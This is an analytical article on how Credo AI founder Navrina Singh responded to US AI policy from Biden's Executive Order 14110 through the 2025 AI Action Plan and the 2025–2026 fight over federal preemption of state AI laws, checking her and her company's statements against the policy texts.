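# Navrina Singh's response to the 2025 US shift on AI policy

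## What changed in US AI policy in January 2025, and how did Singh respond?

Navrina Singh is an engineer and the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells software that companies use to track and control the risks of their AI systems. She sat on a committee that advised the US government on AI under President Joe Biden, and she welcomed Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the following months, his administration published a new AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, and tried to limit state AI laws. Both before and after the change in policy, Singh has told companies that they need AI governance even where no regulation requires it, and Credo AI's revenue depends on companies agreeing with her.

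AI governance means the policies, checks, records and assigned responsibilities by which an organisation controls its use of AI, whether or not a law requires them. AI regulation means binding rules on AI that a government makes and enforces. The two often overlap. In Masters of Scale's *How to make AI more responsible*, a podcast interview from Biden's presidency, Singh gave the example of New York City, which requires employers that buy automated hiring tools to audit them for fairness. The audit is a form of governance that the city's regulation requires. If the city repealed its law, an employer could still run the audit, and Singh argues to companies that they should.

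### Singh and Credo AI

Singh spent more than 18 years at Microsoft and Qualcomm, according to her World Economic Forum biography. She launched Credo AI in March 2020, and her co-founder, Eli Chen, is its chief technology officer. The company had raised about $43 million by mid-2025, when Singh gave a podcast interview to Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange.

In late 2024, Singh explained the product to Krishna Gade, who runs a company that makes AI monitoring tools, in Fiddler's *GRC in Generative AI with Navrina Singh*. A customer registers a "use case", meaning one application of AI in one setting. The software assigns it a risk level based on where the system will run, whom it will affect and what data it uses, and the customer can adjust that level. The software then lists the checks that apply. Credo AI has prepared these in advance from laws, technical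 standards and voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the federal standards institute, and each customer adds its own policies. The software collects test results from the customer's technical systems and approvals from its staff, and flags any use case that no longer complies.

Singh's example was a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits. The software would rate it high-risk because it touches personnel data, and would require tests for leaked personal information and false answers, as well as a named person to vouch for the system before launch. Marketing pictures for internal use would pass without human review. Products bought from outside are harder to assess. The software sends the vendor a questionnaire, but Singh conceded that buyers across the industry often cannot validate what vendors tell them.

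Laws are therefore only one of several inputs to the product. Credo AI can sell it both to an insurer that must comply with a Colorado statute and to a company that no AI statute covers. Singh named Mastercard, Northrop Grumman and Booz Allen among her customers.

Singh's government role was a seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which is part of the Department of Commerce and advises the president. She told Masters of Scale that she had served for the past two years, so she joined in about 2022. It is less clear whether she had left by 2025 and, if so, when. Gade spoke of her membership in the past tense in late 2024, but her host at Intercontinental Exchange introduced her as a current member in mid-2025.

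### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, so most of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told federal departments what to do. Because it was not a statute, the next president could cancel it with a signature.

The strictest requirement that Biden's executive order placed on private companies applied to developers of the most powerful systems. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, developers whose systems posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety had to share their safety test results with the government before release (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025). Singh and Evi Fuelle, Credo AI's global policy director, explained the details to the company's customers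 in an essay, *Understanding the White House Executive Order* (2023). Developers had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and any large computing clusters they acquired. The essay gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations in general and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for systems that process biological sequence data.

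Federal agencies faced stricter requirements. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and operations, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. Under the draft that Fuelle and Singh described, each agency would appoint a chief AI officer. Before using a system that could affect people's rights or safety, an agency would have to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data; test it in realistic conditions; and obtain an evaluation from someone independent of the project. Afterwards the agency would have to keep monitoring the system, train the staff who used it, and notify the public in plain language. OMB finalised this guidance in March 2024 as memo M-24-10, and in October it added a second memo, M-24-18, on buying AI.

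The order required almost nothing new of deployers, the companies that use AI in their own business without building the underlying system. Examples include a retailer with a customer-service chatbot and an insurer that bought a model to process claims. Fuelle and Singh nonetheless told deployers that the order's impact on the private sector would be "far-reaching" and would "inevitably force change". They expected federal contractors to adopt the government's standards and private buyers to use those standards when judging products.

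Their own survey of industries is much more tentative. Effects on banks depended on regulations that agencies had yet to propose, insurers "may face" more scrutiny, and most of the effect on hiring depended on guidance that the Department of Labor had a year to write. The spillover they predicted was plausible, and the think tank Brookings later gave a reason in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025): vendors rarely keep one standard for government customers and another for everyone else. But the spillover would not create a legal duty for companies, and Credo AI had a commercial reason to persuade them that the order concerned them.

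### Singh on the order, 2023 and 2024

In her first comment, Singh welcomed the order as a stopgap, calling it "the right move for right now". Her praise was more measured than that of Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who called it "the gold standard" on a page of tributes published by the White House (2023). Singh said that nobody could expect perfect policy at the outset, while legislation was still under discussion, but that the order showed AI was a top priority for government.

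Singh's essay with Fuelle followed on 16 November 2023. They were enthusiastic about the order, which they found ambitious and broad, but thought it shallow in places. They wrote that computing power was a reasonable first way to choose models for scrutiny but would not serve for long as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. They wanted the government to add direct tests before deployment and evidence from real-world use. Their criticism of the proxy is sound because a count of operations measures the computation used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation.

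They also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. They proposed including specialists in auditing, evaluation and assessment in the drafting of standards, so that the big model developers would not dominate it. This may well be the right remedy, but it would also have favoured firms like Credo AI.

Two weeks later Singh went much further under her own name. In *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, submitted to one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, Singh (2023) urged Congress to require private companies to disclose the percentage they invested in AI safety and governance, their evaluations of their systems' risks, and the steps they took before and after deployment. She doubted that existing agencies could supply all the safeguards needed and saw value in an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI,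 including foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. She also asked for test environments where companies could try to meet new rules without immediate penalties. Overall, though, she asked for more regulation than Executive Order 14110 contained. The statement also promoted a Credo AI product, the AI Trust Report, as one way of making such disclosures, so a legal duty to disclose would probably have brought the company customers.

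By late 2024, Singh had lowered her expectations of Washington. She told Gade that she did not expect a single federal AI law for at least the next couple of years, and that the states would lead. She still supported enforcement, and said in the Masters of Scale interview that "voluntary commitments don't work" for holding large technology companies to safeguards. In both conversations, she also told companies not to treat governance as a response to regulation. She was therefore making the case for governance without regulation before Trump returned to office.

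### The revocation and what replaced the order

Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of Biden's other directives. The immediate effect was limited because agencies had already done most of what Biden had asked. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the outgoing administration had reported that agencies met their goals, apart from a few with deadlines in 2025. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, expected the finished work to stay in place unless agencies moved to replace it, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The change affected developers of the largest models more directly, because the revoked order had required them to report safety tests.

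Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It put three senior White House officials in charge of reviewing everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the officials found to conflict with the new policy, or propose to do so. OMB had to rewrite its two memos. The officials also had 180 days to produce what became the AI Action Plan.

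In *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025), the law firm King & Spalding called the two January orders a rollback but "not complete deregulation". It expected states to keep legislating and developers to face fewer federal reporting and documentation requirements.

OMB's rewritten memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, came out in April 2025 and support that cautious reading. Brookings compared them with the Biden versions and found the continuity more striking than the change. Agencies had to keep their chief AI officers or name one within 60 days; at least 57 agencies had already named one by July 2024. OMB merged Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output serves as a basis for consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services.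 These systems still need testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continuous monitoring and a meaningful way for a human to step in. Agencies can still waive some of these controls, but they must now disclose the waivers publicly.

Some of the changes did loosen the rules. The new list of high-impact uses leaves out two of Biden's examples, election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The deadline for bringing high-impact systems into compliance or shutting them down moved from December 2024 to April 2026. OMB's purchasing rules became stricter in one respect, as a vendor now needs an agency's explicit permission to train a commercial model on the agency's unpublished data. OMB also told agencies to favour American AI.

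These memos bind agencies. They apply to a private contractor only when an agency writes their terms into procurement rules or a contract, and they do not apply to ordinary deployers. They are therefore only suggestive evidence for Singh's argument. They do show that an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI companies still chose to keep inventories, tests and responsible officers for its own systems. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Sets New Direction for AI Policy* (2025) described the new federal approach as "embracing AI governance as an enabler of innovation", which is very close to what Singh had been telling customers the year before. The memos cannot show whether companies get the same benefit from governance.

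Executive Order 14110 had required very little of most companies that only use AI, so its revocation in January 2025 changed very little for them. Other laws that applied to their AI systems stayed in force.

### Singh's response to the revocation

Singh made no known public statement about the revocation between January and March 2025. Her closest dated remark came just before it, at Cisco's mid-January summit in Palo Alto, where she called governance "not just a regulatory necessity" but a strategic advantage, according to Webex's *What's next for AI*. AI Fund's *Credo AI*, an investor's page about the company, lists an undated item headed "Trump's US AI Superpower Ambitions" and credits her there with seeing "continued momentum" in AI, which is not a view on the order. When Intercontinental Exchange asked her in mid-2025 what part governments should play in creating AI guardrails, she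 called their role critical and argued for public-private partnership, but mentioned neither Biden's order nor Trump's.

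## Why did Singh welcome the AI Action Plan?

Six months after revoking Biden's order, the administration published its AI Action Plan, and this time Singh responded at length. She welcomed the plan mainly because one passage attributes the slow spread of AI partly to distrust and a lack of clear governance standards, which is close to what she had been telling companies. She also had a commercial reason to welcome it, because the plan called for more AI in government agencies and large companies, and Credo AI sells to both.

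Singh responded in *America's AI Action Plan: Winning with Trust*, an essay she wrote with Akanksha Ray, which Credo AI published on 6 August 2025. It uses "we" for the company throughout, so it gives a position Singh co-signed rather than her own remarks. The essay is right about the plan's passage on adoption but overstates much of the rest.

### What the plan contains

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 23 July. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. They described AI as a race for global dominance and arranged their proposals under three pillars:

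- **Innovation:** remove regulations that hinder AI, support open models (which anyone can download and modify), fund research, and speed up the use of AI in business and government.
- **Infrastructure:** issue faster permits for data centres and chip factories, expand the electricity grid, train the workers to build all this, and strengthen cybersecurity.
- **International diplomacy and security:** export American AI to allies, keep advanced chips from rivals, and test the most powerful models for national security risks.

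The AI Action Plan lists every proposal under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The plan does not have the force of law, as Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan explained in *AI in every home*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Three executive orders released alongside it do bind agencies, and they cover "woke AI" in the federal government, permits for data centres, and technology exports.

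### Slow adoption as a problem of trust

Singh and Ray found the plan's "most striking insight" in its passage on adoption. According to that passage, the bottleneck is less the supply of AI than its slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations. Sectors such as healthcare lag for reasons that include distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Singh and Ray wrote that this "validates what Credo AI has long advocated". They argue that an organisation that does not trust an AI system will keep it in pilot projects and out of high-stakes work, so the countries that solve the trust problem first will lead in AI.

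Two of the three reasons fit this argument. The third, complex regulation, points towards fewer rules, and Singh and Ray do not discuss it. They also stop quoting just before the plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. The actions the plan then recommends are closer to their position. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools. These sandboxes resemble the test environments Singh requested from the Senate in 2023. The plan also recommends that NIST bring companies and researchers together to develop national AI standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture.

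Still, "validates" is too strong. The passage cites no study or survey, so it shows only that the administration shared part of Singh's diagnosis. Singh and Ray add an Edelman survey of public trust in AI, but they give no evidence that trust determines which country leads. They also claim that the plan has a "central focus on trust" throughout, but it does not. The main text mentions trust in AI in only one other place, where the introduction calls for "trustworthy" tools in a paragraph about freeing AI from ideological bias.

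Kratsios's remarks support their reading better than the plan does. He was one of the plan's three signatories, and his view was much like Singh's. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of an event on 30 July, he gave the example of a financial firm that wants to be sure a model will not leak customers' data. He said NIST standards for evaluating models could make the firm comfortable with deploying it. In October, according to Fox News, he went further and said that AI's benefits "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation" and that safeguards were necessary to earn the public trust that allows fast adoption.

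### Recommendations described as requirements

Singh and Ray wrote of "secure-by-design mandates" and "federal requirements" for AI in safety-critical and homeland security work. Under the plan, such uses only "should" rely on systems that are built to withstand attack and can detect changes in their own performance. As related actions, the Defense Department would keep refining its guidance on responsible AI, and the intelligence agencies would publish a standard for checking their systems. Neither action would impose a duty on ordinary deployers.

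Singh and Ray's evidence on evaluations is also weak, although the plan contains better evidence. They say the plan directs agencies to coordinate "systematic AI testing", and quote a list of the qualities to be tested. In the plan, that list describes a hackathon for academics. A separate section recommends more substantial work, including NIST guidelines for agencies evaluating their own systems, research into how to measure AI, and testbeds for trying systems in realistic settings. Under the third pillar, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also test powerful models for risks such as their use in cyberattacks or weapons development. Singh and Ray were therefore right that the administration supported evaluations, but it was not ordering companies to run them.

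The essay describes support for open models "coupled with governance requirements", but the plan has no such requirements. It lets developers decide whether to release a model. It also recommends making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to access, and helping smaller businesses that want to use open models.

Singh and Ray also praised the plan for building international consensus on governance standards. Their essay's claim about standards holds for the domestic work at NIST but not for diplomacy. The plan tells American diplomats to argue for approaches that "reflect American values", and criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct.

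The essay attributes the words "a one-size-fits-all approach won't work for AI" to the plan, but they do not appear in it. The administration does hold that view. Kratsios told the CSIS audience that each industry's regulators should write its AI rules, and he criticised "one-size-fits-all regulation" before a House subcommittee, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. The misquotation therefore does not misrepresent the policy, but customers reading the essay could reasonably have thought the words came from the plan.

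The plan's section on government use is more balanced. It recommends a purchasing "toolbox", run by the General Services Administration, that would let agencies choose among AI models while complying with privacy, data and transparency laws. Singh and Ray warned that federal use of AI would not scale in the long term unless contracts included governance. That condition is sensible because OMB's memos apply to contractors only through procurement.

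They were less careful about the council of chief AI officers, which the plan would formalise as "the primary venue for interagency coordination". They quoted those words as a sign of "governance leadership" but left out the rest of the phrase, "on AI adoption". The only action in that section that begins with "Mandate" is about giving federal staff access to language models. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the plan, saw this as a loosening of controls. Its *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* contrasted it with Biden's "cumbersome and risk-averse approach to internal AI governance".

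### What the essay leaves out

The essay mentions that the plan recommends revising the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, but not what the revision would remove. The White House wanted NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This mattered to Credo AI's customers because the company's software draws on the framework for some of its checks. Customers could still test a hiring tool for discrimination, which civil rights law prohibits regardless of the framework. But anyone using the framework as a guide to AI risks had reason to want to know which topics would be removed.

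Singh and Ray also omit most of the plan's deregulation. Under the plan, agencies would identify rules that unnecessarily hindered AI and revise or repeal them. The government would review investigations opened under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, and seek to change past FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies would also consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal funds.

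In 2023, Singh urged Congress to pass a disclosure law for AI companies. The plan does not propose one, and she did not call for one in her essay responding to it, though she may still have wanted it.

### Reservations and the sales pitch

Singh and Ray briefly noted some reservations in the essay. They wrote that chief AI officers might lack the budget and staff to produce full guidance for their agencies, and that the plan's impact would depend on how well the government carried it out. They also wanted agencies to keep a consistent vocabulary for AI governance so that their approaches would not diverge.

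Other readers shared Singh and Ray's concern about capacity and gave firmer grounds for it, which suggests that the two had, if anything, understated the problem. IAPP pointed out that the plan relies heavily on NIST, whose staff and budget had been cut. The plan also aims to counter China in international standards bodies, but Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, noted that the State Department had just closed the office responsible for that work.

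Immediately after discussing implementation, they matched six of Credo AI's services to parts of the plan. The first is an inventory of a customer's AI systems, which they call "essential for the systematic evaluation that the Action Plan mandates". The plan does not mandate such an evaluation. An inventory may well be useful anyway, but a chief AI officer who believed the evaluation was required would have had more reason to buy one.

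### Did the plan reflect Credo AI's advice?

Singh and Ray said they were "heartened to see our recommendations" in the plan. They listed standards, evaluations, open source, governance across the AI supply chain, trustworthy use in government and the focus on trust, but did not quote the recommendations or say when Credo AI had made them. The White House had asked the public for ideas in February 2025, and NITRD's official archive holds 10,068 replies. It is unclear whether Credo AI sent one of them.

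Credo AI had raised some of these subjects earlier. *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Gamboa, 2024) gave the company's advice on how to improve standards development, and Singh had called for direct testing of models in her 2023 essay with Fuelle. The plan therefore included things that Credo AI had wanted on standards and evaluations.

Credo AI was one of many organisations whose recommendations resembled parts of the plan. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) had asked for trustworthy AI in federal agencies and support for open source. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a nonprofit that later joined a coalition against the administration's AI agenda, had made similar requests about standards, evaluations and government use. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the AI developer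 Anthropic and a trade association for wholesalers each said that the plan reflected their submissions. According to MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours more oversight of AI, also found its proposals in the plan. Because so many organisations saw their own advice there, Credo AI's claim to have done so is weak evidence that it had any influence.

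### The critics' case

Privacy and consumer groups saw the plan very differently. On the day it was released, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), accusing the administration of ignoring well-documented harms from an unregulated industry. EPIC's best evidence is the plan's instruction to review FTC cases, which it argued would put business interests ahead of consumer protection if interpreted broadly. That caveat matters because changing an existing FTC order is a complex process that involves the courts, as IAPP noted.

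The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, joined more than 90 organisations in launching a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The institute's directors said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. But the coalition announced its alternative before the official text came out, so its statement is evidence of industry lobbying and of what the groups expected, not of what the plan contains.

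The plan's text supports the charge of deregulation, but the charge that it ignores harms goes too far. It has proposals on deepfakes, workers who lose their jobs to AI, failures of critical systems, and biological weapons. It is much weaker on the ordinary decisions that AI systems make about people. IAPP compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations and found that many had wanted limits on high-risk uses and a national privacy law, neither of which the plan proposed. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier found in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* that the plan did little about concerns over AI in lending, particularly in deciding who gets credit.

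Some critics of the plan shared Singh's premise. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that public trust and safeguards would help the United States lead in AI, Government Technology reported. He welcomed the plan's oversight of biological risks but objected to its targeting of state safeguards.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published the response most useful for judging Singh's essay. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for open models and evaluations, and agreed that confidence in AI systems would promote adoption. But it said the plan did too little to ensure that the private systems companies and individuals use are safe, or that deployers have good reason to trust them. It recommended independent assurance, meaning outside checks on qualities such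 as safety, security and transparency. Companies like Credo AI would probably gain business from such checks, but the criticism also counts against the essay, because Singh and Ray had praised the plan for already making trust a requirement.

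## Where does Singh stand on federal preemption of state AI laws?

Singh has made no known public statement for or against federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress and the White House have argued about it since May 2025, and the outcome affects many of the laws that Credo AI builds into its software. Singh has said that AI rules should differ by sector, and her company has offered to help design a national framework. Both are compatible with wanting states to keep their own AI laws.

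### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* by the free-market think tank R Street. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) says it would have halted more than 1,000 state AI bills, though many of those proposals would have failed anyway.

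Supporters in the Senate tried to save the moratorium by softening it. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that apply generally rather than only to AI, and tied it to new federal money for broadband, according to the LawAI blog of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

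The vote count overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, joined the majority once it was clear that the compromise had failed. In December, he stood beside Trump in the Oval Office as the president displayed an order against state AI laws. In the law review article *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) argued that the debate had exposed "persistent structural pressures to centralize authority", and the administration's next steps support this argument.

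Three weeks after the vote, the administration used its AI Action Plan to put a condition on some federal funds. A state could keep a strict AI law but might lose a grant because of it.

In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as quoted by WLF (2026), a legal foundation in Washington. In his executive order of 11 December, he argued that a patchwork of state laws could raise compliance costs, affect interstate commerce and slow innovation. He told White House officials to draft recommendations for a uniform federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

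The order could not cancel a state statute, but the administration could still challenge one in court. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ*.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, while Congress had stalled. State lawmakers were working on bills about how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and how developers should prevent a catastrophe. These bills were narrower than earlier ones that governors had blocked as too hard on the industry.

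### Federal bills in 2026

The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) called them the administration's most concrete statement yet of what it wanted from Congress. The administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but leave several categories of state law alone, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The number of state laws that survived would therefore depend largely on which burdens Congress considered undue.

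In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It paired federal safety rules for developers of the most advanced models with a three-year preemption clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the clause as focused on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which would make it much narrower than the moratorium.

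Critics objected to both the draft's safety rules and its preemption of state laws. An AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, called the safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI models, but found the preemption so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

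In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

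Three bills on advanced AI led the debate by early December 2026, and Congress had passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do this:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
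- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three December bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. Trahan's own position had changed since June, when her draft with Obernolte included three years of preemption. The December bills would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, whereas the White House wanted to limit at least some kinds of state law. The bills also concentrate on developers of advanced models, so even if Congress passed one, an insurer or employer that merely used AI would still have to follow the state laws that cover it.

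### The cost of many rules and the risk of none

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow and that companies should face a single national standard. The moratorium's backers wanted consistent law and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). Business groups kept making the case after the Senate vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained of a landscape "hobbled by conflicting state-level laws" in its *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

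The argument for preemption is strongest where obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Where the laws merely differ, a company can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest, but it still has to keep track of each one. That work is a real burden, especially for small companies without a legal department.

Opponents answer that the moratorium would have removed state rules without supplying federal ones. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that it would have virtually eliminated targeted state regulation of AI and "replaced it with nothing". A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium because Congress had not established guardrails, according to Tech Policy Press' *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Shortsighted and Ill-Conceived*. General laws on matters such as fraud would still have applied to AI, particularly under the Senate's version.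 But states would have lost the power to enforce rules written specifically for AI, such as a required test of an automated hiring tool.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a position between the two sides. It considered preempting all state AI laws probably unnecessary for now, and proposed that Congress start by preempting them on a few subjects, most obviously national security. It saw some value in letting states experiment with transparency rules first.

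By March 2026 the remaining disagreement was largely about timing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described a consensus against preemption without an accompanying national framework. But two months earlier, in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organisations had urged Congress to preempt certain state laws for a limited period while it developed a framework.

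Congress's record since then supports waiting for the framework before preempting state laws. If the moratorium had become law in July 2025, states could not have enforced their AI laws for the next 17 months, and Congress would still have had no general framework to replace them.

### Credo AI's statement on the order

Credo AI responded to the December order five days later with *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort* (2025). The company published the statement under its own name, not Singh's, so it is only indirect evidence of her position.

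Credo AI wrote that the order signalled a shift towards a more centralised framework that "could preempt existing state-level requirements". That wording was accurate because displacing those laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. But the company did not explain this, and a customer without legal advice might have wondered whether state laws still applied.

Credo AI's practical advice assumed that state laws still mattered. The company told businesses to prepare to align their controls, documentation and oversight "across state, federal, and international frameworks without constant reinvention". This was sound advice, because a business that dropped its work on state laws in December 2025, expecting Washington to preempt them, would have been wrong a year later. The advice also gave businesses a reason to buy Credo AI's software, which the company promoted in the same statement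 by calling itself "a trusted operating system for the AI stack".

The company took no side on preemption itself. It did not repeat Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws or call any state law a burden. It also did not object to limiting state laws or warn of a regulatory gap if states had to stop regulating AI before Congress acted.

In the statement, Credo AI comes closest to taking a side when it offers to work with "the Administration, Congress, and industry leaders" on a national framework. Its omission of state governments is only weak evidence that it prefers federal regulation, because the statement responds to a federal order. Helping to write a national framework is also different from supporting preemption, since a framework can leave stronger state laws in place, as the December 2026 bills would.

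Credo AI has commercial interests on both sides. State laws give companies a reason to buy its software, and preemption with no replacement would remove some of that demand. A national framework that required evaluations could create more demand. Openly opposing the order might have offended an administration the company hoped to work with. These interests may explain its neutrality, but the company has given no reason for it.

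### Singh's case for rules by sector

Six weeks after the order, Singh returned to regulation under her own name in *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026*, an essay on the World Economic Forum's annual meeting (Singh, 2026). She criticised what she called the "peanut butter approach" of applying identical requirements to every use of AI. She argued that it creates compliance work without addressing the actual risks, because a healthcare AI system can cause different harms from a product recommendation tool. She wanted common principles, such as transparency, accountability and fairness, with detailed requirements for each sector.

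She had held this view for years. In her 2023 statement to the Senate, Singh noted that she had testified on the subject to a House subcommittee the year before. She gave the example of fairness, which has no single definition that suits every use of AI.

Singh objects to rules that treat all uses of AI alike, whichever government writes them. States and cities can regulate by sector, as Colorado does for insurers and New York City does for hiring tools. The federal government can too, through the agencies that supervise banks or approve medical devices. Either level of government could also write a single law for every use.

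Singh's preference for building on existing regulation conflicts somewhat with broad preemption. She wrote that AI policy should take account of existing regulation in established sectors, such as financial services and healthcare. In the United States, states are the main regulators of insurance and share the supervision of banks with federal agencies, so her approach would leave some regulation of AI to the states. She has not drawn this conclusion herself.

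Her call for "strong regulatory guardrails" to protect minors also doesn't show where she stands on preemption, since she could have been supporting federal rules, state rules or both. Child protection was one of the seven areas in which the White House recommended federal legislation, and state lawmakers were already writing rules on children's use of chatbots.

The best evidence that Singh favours federal over state regulation of AI is from 2023, when she told the Senate that the federal AI regulator she proposed would bring "consolidation and enforcement". But she was comparing that regulator with oversight scattered across federal agencies, and did not mention state law.

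She also spoke at a summit in Washington in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote. According to Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race* (2025), she called the AI Action Plan a good start and said that stronger governance was not the same as more regulation. The short report includes no comment from her on state laws.

Singh's most direct remarks on the states and Washington still come from the late-2024 Fiddler interview, before the moratorium existed, when she predicted that the states would lead. She agreed with Krishna Gade that state laws would be fragmented but did not say whether she welcomed them. When Gade asked how companies should prepare for so many state rules, she began with what she called "a shameless plug" for Credo AI.

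## Why does Singh say companies need AI governance when regulation recedes?

Singh argues that regulation was never the main reason for AI governance. In her view, companies hold back AI they do not trust, and governance builds that trust. She says companies then adopt AI faster, which helps the United States compete with China. Companies that use AI to make decisions about people have good reason to govern it, because anti-discrimination law still applies when AI regulation recedes. The evidence that governance speeds adoption is weaker, and the claim about China is the weakest part of her argument.

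### Governance is broader than compliance

Singh calls it a "myth" that governance and regulation are the same thing. At a Fortune conference in December 2025, she explained that governance also means checking that a product works reliably and fits the company's values (Estrada, 2025, *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags*). Her example was PepsiCo, a Credo AI client that cares a great deal about its reputation and so wants its customer-facing AI to be reliable, fair and in keeping with its brand, which obeying the law alone wouldn't guarantee.

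She had made the same case in about 2024 in a McKinsey podcast interview, *Keeping artificial intelligence real*. Companies that adopted governance "just to check boxes" would not win, she said, while those that used it to build trust would gain customers faster and keep them longer. She also expected laws like the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to appear across the world. That forecast has held up less well than her advice not to build governance around regulation. Washington has since revoked Executive Order 14110, Colorado has narrowed its AI law, and the EU has postponed much of the AI Act.

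### From trust to the race with China

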